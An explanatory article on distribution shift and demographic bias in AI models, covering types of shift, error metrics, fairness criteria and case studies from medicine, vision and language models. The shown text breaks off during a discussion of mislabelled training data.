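# Distribution shift and demographic bias: why an AI model's outputs should not be trusted blindly

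## What are distribution shift and demographic bias?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test an AI model and the data the model receives in use. Demographic bias is a systematic difference in a model's errors or decisions between groups of people, for instance by race, sex or age. When the difference is between countries, regions or the language varieties tied to them, it is called geographic bias. Both problems can occur even when developers are careful. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic model trained on patients from another city, or a bank might use a model to score applicants from a district where it has made few loans. Even if the model's test score is excellent and accurately reported, it may be a poor guide to how well the model will assess these people.

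### What a test score measures

Most current AI models learn from examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, X (a scan, a loan application), with the correct answer, Y (tumour or no tumour, repaid or defaulted). Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and answer. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. Developers then test it on examples they kept out of training.

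That score predicts performance in use only if the new cases come from the same distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this the fundamental assumption of most machine learning. Ordinary testing can easily miss a failure of this assumption, because developers usually collect one dataset, shuffle it and split it in two. The test part then resembles the training part much more closely than either resembles data from next year's customers.

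*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy samples. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits. It would also have done well on held-out samples from the same two sources. In a clinic, where the sick and the healthy are both older men, those differences would not help it detect the disease. Researchers call such features shortcuts, meaning that they predict the answer in the training data but have no reliable link to it elsewhere.

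Likewise, a language model's high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, indicates how well it will answer users' questions only to the extent that those questions resemble the benchmark's.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. In the other factorization, P(Y) is how common each answer is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

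In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not ("covariates" is statisticians' word for inputs). The textbook's example is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a more practical example, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Since the right answer for each input stays the same, the shift would not harm a model that had captured P(Y|X) perfectly for every possible input. Real models only approximate it, and the approximation tends to be worst where training examples were scarce.

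In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Flu causes fever in July just as it does in January, but a feverish patient in July is much less likely to have flu. González and colleagues point out that when P(Y) changes, P(Y|X) generally changes too, even though the disease itself has not. A model trained on January data will therefore overdiagnose flu in July.

In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. A customer who orders "a coke" wants a cola in some parts of the United States and may want any fizzy drink in others. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over the years, so the same symptoms receive a different diagnosis. This kind of shift is the hardest to detect. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of everyone agreeing overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats. The pictures would look the same as before, so nobody could detect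 the change without new correct answers to compare.

Which kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether the input causes the answer or the reverse. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tie covariate shift to problems where the input determines the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift to problems where the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. They also complain, with reason, that the vocabulary is inconsistent. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift", concept shift is also called "concept drift", and they found one published definition of covariate shift that contradicts the others.

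Real changes seldom involve only covariate shift or only label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) notes the criticism that assuming either one alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that combines them. In an example from school software, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly on data from up to four school years later. The study measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). AUC fell by roughly 0.03 for an old statistical model with about 2,000 parameters and by roughly 0.17 for a neural network with 12.4 million.

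Lee and colleagues interpret the losses as vulnerability to concept shift. They may be right, but over the same five school years the share of correct answers in the data fell from 72.8% to 66.0%, and the students changed too. The losses alone are not enough to tell whether concept shift or these other changes caused them.

### Counting errors

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, counts all mistakes equally, even when their consequences are very different. For a model that flags patients who may have a disease, the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of ill patients it misses. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill.

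The table applies one imaginary model to two clinics with 1,000 patients each.

| | Clinic A: 500 ill | Clinic B: 100 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients the model flags | 450 | 90 |
| Healthy patients the model flags | 50 | 90 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 50% | 18% |

The clinics differ only by label shift. The model has the same accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate at both, but its flags are right nine times in ten at clinic A and only half the time at clinic B. A doctor who moved from A to B and kept trusting flags as before would send many healthy people for treatment.

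Many models give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency, so that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Calibration depends on the cases the score is applied to. González and colleagues note that a model cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift. A score can also be calibrated overall but not within groups. Suppose equal numbers of men and women receive a score of 0.7, and 90% of those men and 50% of those women have the disease. The score is calibrated for the whole group, but it is too low for the men and too high for the women. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore defines calibration as a fairness criterion within each group, so that a score of 0.7 must mean a 70% chance whichever group a person belongs to.

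A "positive" is whichever outcome the model is meant to detect. In lending, that can be default or repayment. Switching from one to the other turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so it helps to check which definition was used before comparing figures.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model is right 97% of the time for 90% of its users and 77% of the time for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%, which is the figure the developer reports. A model that was right 95% of the time for everybody would have the same overall accuracy.

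If the model handles one case for each of 1,000 users, it makes 50 errors, with 27 among the 900 people in the larger group and 23 among the 100 in the smaller one. The smaller group is a tenth of the users but gets 46% of the errors, and its error rate of 23% is nearly eight times the larger group's 3%. A developer who looks only at the average also has little reason to fix this disparity, since an extra percentage point of accuracy raises the average by 0.9 points if it comes from the larger group and by 0.1 if it comes from the smaller. The 95% figure also holds only for this mix of users. In a town where the two groups are equal in size, the same model would score 87%, even though its accuracy for each group would be unchanged.

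The obvious remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group, but results for small groups are noisy. If the test set contains 100 people from the smaller group, a measured accuracy of 77% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 85%. With ten people, a single mistake changes the result by ten percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard fairness measures often give false alarms because of noise when auditors look at combinations such as race with sex and age. The same measures, with their fixed thresholds, miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara recommends fitting the statistical test to the size of the group and saying when there are too few people to tell.

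### Two criteria of fairness

Write A for the group a person belongs to and Ŷ for the model's decision, with Ŷ = 1 as the "yes". A model satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity, when it says yes to the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this criterion. First, a lender could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, and still pass if it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail.

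Their alternative is equalized odds. Among people with the same true answer, the decision must not depend on the group:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires false positive rates and false negative rates to be the same across groups. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people whose true outcome is the favourable one. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

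If the two clinics in the table were two groups of patients at one hospital, the model would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, because it would flag 50% of one group and 18% of the other. Its precision would also differ between the groups. The usual fairness criteria conflict when groups differ in how often the true answer is positive. Equalized odds also depends heavily on the record of true answers. If Y is a new arrest, used because nobody can observe every new offence, a model with equal error rates will still reflect any unevenness that policing introduced into the record.

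### Errors, decisions and unlawful discrimination

A model's decision rates can differ between groups even when its error rates don't, and vice versa. The hospital model flags one group far more often than the other, but its error rates are the same for both. Conversely, a lender might approve half of each group but reject twice as large a share of the applicants who would have repaid in one group as in the other.

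A real gap in errors between groups is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, apply the terms for distribution shift to groups within a single dataset. Two groups can differ by covariate shift, for instance because one is older, or by label shift, because one has more of the disease. Even the best possible model will then usually score differently on each. Equal scores don't prove fairness either, particularly when data collection left out part of a group. Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to state what they assume causes the difference and to control for it.

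An error rate alone does not establish unlawful discrimination, which is a legal finding. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where the decision process itself handles groups differently, from disparate impact, where the outcomes are unequal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, most statutes measure disparate impact as a ratio of selection rates. The best-known version is the US four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%. A lender that approved 60% of one group and 40% of another would have a ratio of 67% and could face scrutiny. Whether it had broken the law would still depend on the statute, the kind of decision and the lender's justification. Removing race or sex from the inputs doesn't rule out discrimination, because a postcode or a college can act as a proxy for either.

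### Explanations and blind trust

Comparing a model's rates across groups doesn't show how it reached any one output. This matters because, as Ferrara explains, a model can count one feature in a group's favour and another against it, so that the effects cancel and the approval rates come out equal.

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Feature attribution assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output, such as how much income and postcode each contributed to a refusal. A counterfactual test changes one detail of the input, such as the name on a CV, and checks whether the output changes. Language models can also generate written reasons, either before the answer, in a chain of thought, or after it. Any of these explanations can sound sensible and still be incorrect.

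Blind trust means acting on a model's output without evidence that the model works for that kind of case. If a clinic has tested a model on a large sample of its own patients, a doctor there can act on an output she cannot explain without trusting it blindly. A doctor who accepts a model's explanation because it is fluent is trusting it blindly if nobody has tested the model on patients like hers.

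## Why does a model that tested well do worse on new kinds of input?

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting even though nobody has changed it. The new setting may contain more of the cases the model always handled poorly. The condition it detects may be rarer there, or a shortcut that worked in the training data may stop working. The model often still reports the same confidence as before, so the people who rely on it get no warning.

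### More of the difficult cases

In the earlier example, the model was right for 97% of a larger group and 77% of a smaller one. When the smaller group's share of users rose from 10% to 50%, the model's overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%.

A developer who knows the new shares can predict this fall from the old test results. The larger group shrinks from 90% of cases to 50%, so each of its test cases gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each case from the smaller group gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average of the old results is 87%. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and its general form is:

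E_new[L(X,Y)] = E_old[w(X) L(X,Y)], where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

L is the loss, a penalty for each output. For counting errors, it is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. E_old is the average over the data the developers had, and E_new is the average over data from the new setting. The identity holds because averaging over the old data multiplies each loss by P_old(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves P_new(x). The identity assumes covariate shift, under which a given input has the same correct answer in both settings. If the relation between input and answer has changed too, the weights have to compare joint probabilities of input and answer, and estimating those requires some correct answers from the new setting.

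The cancellation also requires P_old(x) to be above zero. An input that never occurred in the old data has no old case to reweight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss is then lower than the true loss for every possible model, provided the loss is never exactly zero. Suppose a new town has 40% of its users in the larger group, 40% in the smaller one and 20% in a third group absent from the test data. The weighted errors add up to 0.4 × 3% + 0.4 × 23% = 10.4%. The true error rate is 10.4% plus a fifth of the third group's error rate, which nobody has measured. If the model is wrong for half of that group, the true error rate is 20.4%.

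Fang and colleagues also illustrate the problem using a large square divided into four small ones. The training points came only from the two squares on the left, and the test points came from all four. In one version of the task, a model trained with importance weights did well anyway, and in another it failed completely. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from the training points alone.

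Even when the old data covers every kind of input, the weights can be too uneven to use. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the resulting model can be overly sensitive to a single data point. For example, a group might make up one in 1,000 of the old cases and half of the new ones. In a test set of 1,000 old cases, the one person from that group gets a weight of 500, so half the estimate depends on whether the model was right about that person. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power below 1, which shrinks the extreme ones but corrects only part of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the developer does not know, including how severe the shift is.

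Reweighting can also help to diagnose a loss after it has happened. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, consider a model that learned to predict employment from census data in West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Let R_old(x) be the model's average loss for people with characteristics x in West Virginia, and R_new(x) the same for Maryland. Let S be a distribution of characteristics that are common in both states. The change in loss then splits into three parts:

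E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new])

The first part is large if Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data may be enough to deal with it. The second is large if people with the same characteristics have different chances of being employed in the two states, which may require new training data or additional inputs. The third is large if the model does badly on kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia, which calls for a survey of those groups. Cai and colleagues admit that the line between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The method also needs some correct answers from Maryland, though far fewer than training a new model would take.

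WILDS, a 2020 benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, includes satellite images from different years and regions. Cai and colleagues used these images to study why a popular method of adapting models did no better on them than ordinary training.

### A rarer condition

Medical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of ill patients a model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves alone. These are 100% minus the false negative rate and 100% minus the false positive rate. As the example of the two clinics showed, precision also depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is:

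precision = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 20% of 1,000 patients are ill, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 ill and 80 healthy people, so about 69% of its flags are right. If only 2% are ill, the same model flags 18 ill and 98 healthy people, so about 16% are right.

The same calculation is easier in odds. A flag from this model multiplies the odds of disease by 90/10 = 9. At 20% prevalence the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, and at 2% they go from 1:49 to 9:49. A clinic that knows its own prevalence can correct for label shift with this calculation, as long as the model flags the same proportions of ill and healthy patients as it did in testing.

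In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) developed five models at a hospital in Ilsan, South Korea, and tested them at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a US database of hospital records. One of the models, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences of measurements), did well on MIMIC-IV by the usual measures. Its specificity was almost the same as at Ilsan (87.4% and 87.6%), and its sensitivity rose from 89.8% to 99.3%. But only 4.9% of the MIMIC-IV group developed the injury, compared with 11.4% of patients at Ilsan, and the model's precision fell from 48.2% to 28.6%. This means its alerts were right about half the time at Ilsan but less than a third of the time on MIMIC-IV.

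### Shortcuts that stop working

Training lowers the average loss on the training data, and any feature that predicts the answer there can help lower it, whatever the reason for the link. Suppose a developer wants a model to tell pickup trucks from city cars, and 95% of the training photographs show either a pickup in the countryside or a city car in a street. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. If the vehicles are small and blurred, a model that uses only their shape might be right 90% of the time. Training will then favour the background, because nothing in the data marks it as irrelevant. Even when shape is the better guide, the background may be easier to learn, and once the loss is low, further training does little to make the model use shape.

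A test set from the same source has the same defect. Out of 1,000 test photographs, about 50 will show a pickup in a street or a city car in a field. The background model gets all 50 wrong and scores 95%, which looks better than the shape model's 90%. In a town where both vehicles appear against both backgrounds equally often, the background model is right half the time, while the shape model is still right 90% of the time. A larger test from the original source would only measure the 95% more precisely. To find the problem, the developer has to collect photographs somewhere else or examine the 50 exceptions separately, which requires already suspecting the background.

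Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data can also overstate its accuracy when both sets contain pictures of the same thing. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a small neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types. The photographs came from a Vienna collection that often included several of one lesion. When they split the collection at random, so that pictures of the same lesion could appear in both the training and the test data, accuracy was 81.7%. When they kept all pictures of a lesion together, it was 79.5%. The drop was larger for two standard networks first trained on everyday photographs, from 87.0% to 82.5% and from 89.9% to 85.0%. All of these tests used the Vienna photographs, so they don't measure any further loss of accuracy on photographs from elsewhere.

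### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence often doesn't fall when an input is unlike its training data, so users can't rely on it as a warning. Most classifiers divide 100% confidence among the categories they were trained on, so a model trained on seven types of skin lesion will divide it among those seven even if someone uploads a picture of a carpet.

A model's confidence can even rise on unfamiliar input, as the simplest kind of classifier shows. It computes a score s from the input and turns it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 4 gives 98%. The score grows steadily as the input moves away from the boundary between the two answers, and it keeps growing past the farthest training example. The probability therefore depends only on the input's distance from the boundary, even when the input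 is unlike anything in the training data. Deep networks compute their scores in a more complicated way, but most deep classifiers convert them to probabilities similarly.

Researchers have tried to fix this. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses importance weights to calibrate confidence, and needs only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Like other uses of importance weights, it cannot help with inputs that have no counterpart in the training data. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) models the typical features of each class and uses them to judge when an output is likely to be wrong. This method beat rival methods on newly collected photographs and on digitally corrupted ones, but was less effective on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally occurring but unusually hard photographs. Error detection therefore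 tends to work under mild shifts and weaken under severe ones, where users need it most. So monitoring a model or letting it abstain cannot depend on its stated confidence alone.

### How large are the losses in medicine?

Some of the best measurements of this problem come from medicine, because hospitals record who turned out to be ill. In a well-known early case, outside researchers in 2021 tested a sepsis model from the software company Epic that was in use at hundreds of US hospitals. They found that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

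Vaussenat and colleagues ran their Vienna model, without retraining, on skin photographs from Barcelona. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, a loss of 16.5 percentage points, or about 14 if measured from the corrected starting point of 79.5%. Sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common types in the collection, fell further, from 45.2% to 18.6%, so the model missed more than four melanomas in five.

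A different mix of diagnoses in Barcelona could explain some of the lost accuracy, but label shift alone does not change sensitivity. So the Barcelona melanomas, or the photographs of them, must have differed from the Viennese ones in ways that affected the model's predictions. The model was already poor at recognising melanoma in Vienna, but its average accuracy didn't show this because 67% of the Vienna photographs were of ordinary moles, which it recognised 95.6% of the time.

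The same study tested a pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou, China. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. Nearly all the errors were false alarms. Sensitivity was 99.4%, but specificity was 59.4%, so the model flagged two in five healthy people. Its AUC was still 0.949, so it ranked patients well, but its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. A new cut-off based on local X-rays could probably recover much of the lost accuracy. The 97.9% figure is somewhat high because the researchers had adjusted the training schedule after the standard one failed on the Guangzhou X-rays. With a fixed rule, accuracy averaged 92.5%.

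Both were small research models, which Vaussenat and colleagues call "benchmark artifacts, not deployable tools". Their results show how badly a model can perform on new kinds of input, but they can't be used to estimate how commercial products usually perform.

The kidney study had more mixed results. It compared five kinds of model at three sites, using data from 157,323 admissions. Some versions of each model were trained to recognise the injury at its onset (0 hours), and others to predict it 72 hours ahead. The table gives the AUC for each.

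| Model | Ilsan, 0 h | Chuncheon, 0 h | MIMIC-IV, 0 h | Ilsan, 72 h | Chuncheon, 72 h | MIMIC-IV, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| LSTM | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
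| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.620 |

At onset, the three neural networks did at least as well on the American patients as at home. The convolutional network scored highest at Ilsan but fell below XGBoost at Chuncheon. The transformer was the weakest of the three networks at Ilsan, but its score barely dropped at Chuncheon. The Ilsan scores were therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for Chuncheon.

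Deep learning generalised better than the two simpler methods in the 0-hour models on MIMIC-IV, but both simpler methods beat all three networks in the 72-hour models at Chuncheon. Lee, Yoon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deep learning generalises better. The MIMIC-IV group was also unusual because the study required 72 hours of data before an injury, which excluded many intensive-care patients who fell ill early and left only 273 cases.

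A model can receive unfamiliar inputs even in the same hospital, if staff use it differently from the way developers tested it. The researchers simulated continuous monitoring, with a new prediction every 12 hours. At a cut-off of 0.5, the convolutional network raised alerts for more than 98.6% of the patients who did not develop the injury, while the transformer raised them for between 7.1% and 7.6%.

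These are single studies, but a review can show what is typical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, combined 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, or its complications. Only nine included external validation. Average sensitivity was 92% and average specificity 94% in the other 20 studies. In the nine, the averages were 90% and 92%, only two percentage points lower on each measure.

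But an average over studies is a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one hospital. Across the nine studies, the 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity was 77% to 96%. The 95% prediction interval, which shows where the result of a new, similar study would likely fall, was 32% to 99%. For specificity, the prediction interval was 53% to 99%. A hospital that adopted such a model could reasonably expect anything from near-perfect detection to missing about two in three patients who have the condition.

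Part of that width comes from having only nine studies. Across all 29 studies, the prediction interval for sensitivity was narrower, at 56% to 99%. The comparison of averages is also weak, because the averages come from different models in different studies rather than from the same model tested at different sites. Wang and colleagues describe the internal and external results as significantly different, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. They also judged 22 of the 29 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias, and none of the 29 reported whether its model was calibrated.

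### Does training on web-scale data help?

The models in the previous section learned from thousands or tens of thousands of cases. The largest vision and language models learn from billions of images or pages, so fewer inputs are new to them. In terms of importance weighting, P_old(x) is above zero for many more values of x.

This has made older tests of robustness much easier. ObjectNet, a 2019 test, shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on it for a model trained on large amounts of social-media data. ImageNet-C, another standard test, adds blur, noise and similar defects to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer measures what its designers intended. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily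 found pictures with the same defects. A model trained on such images may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data already included blur and noise.

They therefore invented six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, such as covering a photograph with small patches of other images ("stickers") or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. One large web-trained model sorted the undistorted photographs into 16 categories with 99.8% accuracy, but its accuracy averaged only 24.6% with stickers and 45.2% with mosaics. After training on the distortions, the same model reached 67.4% and 80.6%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to do better.

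People also found these images hard. Li and colleagues tested 19 volunteers in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best volunteers on most of the distortions. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on such tests. The volunteers saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, and the researchers had deliberately made the strongest distortions nearly impossible, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to everyday performance. Still, the best models must have learned something more general than a list of known defects. They often got different images wrong than people did, so it is risky for a user to assume that an image that looks easy is easy for the model.

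Training on web-scale data does not remove shortcuts either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text descriptions. The test pictures were artificial and showed a car against a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The models had to identify the type of car even when the background and the object both suggested the wrong one. The score was each model's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst.

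Larger models did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on the car pictures, where the correlation was 0.05. Two models with almost equal ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the car test. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the misleading clues must have led the second model to wrong answers.

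Training data mattered more than model size. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with the car score. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, which is too strong a conclusion because the two averages cover different sets of models. However, comparisons that changed only the training data also favored filtered data. Enlarging a model while keeping everything else fixed made no consistent difference to the car score, which rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, with an average drop of 4.2 points.

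Broad training seems to help language models in a new hospital too. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 689 emergency patients at one Korean hospital to predict the urgency of 580 patients at another, on a five-level scale. Logistic regression was right 47.2% of the time and XGBoost 34.2%. A language model was right 52.0% of the time with no examples, and 71.8% when its instructions included 40 similar patients from the first hospital. The study does not report scores for new patients at the first hospital, so the results don't show how much accuracy any method lost at the second. With only 689 training cases, XGBoost might have done badly at the first hospital as well.

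### What still breaks

Language models can still do worse when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the original version of a set of questions with a stricter score that takes reworded versions into account. GPT-4.1 scored 94.4% on the original questions and 84.6% on the stricter measure. Step-by-step reasoning seems to reduce the drop without eliminating it. The small model Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 80.7% to 52.6% without reasoning, and from 98.4% to 91.3% with it.

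*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 of its test items. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate moved from 36% to 34%, and Gemini 3 Pro's moved from 68% to 76%. This does not contradict the previous finding, because a failure rate can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The overall rate is enough for comparing models, but a person who asks one question needs to know whether the answer would change if the question were phrased differently.

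*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that systems with strong results on everyday photographs may do much worse on specialist material such as medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. It also describes tests that change a detail the answer depends on, such as a number in a chart or the colour of an object. The model's answer often stays the same, probably because it relies on what such pictures usually show, which is a shortcut of the kind described above.

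Models also do worse in languages with little text online. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a test on which guessing would score 50%. The best open models, from Google's Gemma family, scored nearly 99% in the languages with the most data, but every family of models scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with little or no data. The pattern also held for TinyAya, a small model whose developers had claimed that it supports languages more equally.

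In translation, the gap between widely used languages and languages with little data is closing. *M-GATE* (2026) found that over successive model releases, average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little data and from 0.82 to 0.85 for widely used ones. The best recent models reached about 0.74 for languages with little data. Results still depend heavily on the model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 for well-resourced languages and 79.4 for poorly resourced ones, and the next-best model scored 64.4 for the poorly resourced ones.

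The gap between rare and widely used languages may already have closed on some tasks. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four leading models translated patient leaflets into languages such as Haitian Creole as faithfully as into widely used ones. However, leaflets are formal and predictable, and the study used automated measures to avoid needing bilingual experts for every language. Those measures may themselves be less reliable in rare languages. The amount of training data also doesn't fully explain the gap. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages and found that they consistently did better in several Romance languages than in English, including some with less data. People did better than the models in all 12 languages.

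Finally, the world keeps changing after a model's training data ends, which causes concept shift. The question "Who is the prime minister?" has the same wording after an election but a different correct answer, and a test written before the election still lists the old answer as correct. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) found that language models did progressively worse on text from later periods, and that making them larger was not enough to fix the problem. Many current models can search the web, which helps if they search and find an up-to-date page. Otherwise, a model may name the previous prime minister as fluently as when that answer was correct.

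## Why do a model's errors fall more heavily on some demographic groups?

A model can perform as well in use as it did in testing and still make far more mistakes on one group than on another. The cause may be the training examples, the labels (the answers attached to those examples), the instruments that produced the inputs, or a decision made after training, such as where to set a cut-off. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, adding more Black patients to the training data won't help if the labels understate how ill Black patients are.

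### Too few examples of a group

A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. To learn which details separate two people, the model needs many examples of people who look somewhat alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the extreme example of a training set that includes only one Black person. The model would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person and learn little about telling Black people apart, so it would report matches between different Black people.

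The best evidence that training data contributes to unequal error rates comes from comparing face-recognition software developed in different parts of the world. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' software on photographs the companies never see, found that algorithms from Asian countries did not have the gap for Asian faces that others had. If some faces were simply harder to recognize, the developer's location should not matter. NIST told Scientific American that the result suggested better training data could help, but it did not know what data the developers had used.

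Training a model on equal numbers of faces from each group does not always make it equally accurate for every group. The public dataset BUPT-Balancedface contains as many Indian, Asian and African faces as Caucasian ones, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces appeared larger. According to the Federation of American Scientists, models trained on balanced data have still done better on some groups than others, and less balanced data has sometimes given more equal results. Hairstyles and beards may also make some groups easier or harder to recognise. Companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap in commercial products comes from that data.

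### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A model trained on plenty of examples from a group can still perform badly for that group if the labels are wrong in a way that depends on the group. In a well-known case from the 2010s, US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Its developers wanted to find the patients who would be most ill, but trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable substitute because ill people generally need more care.

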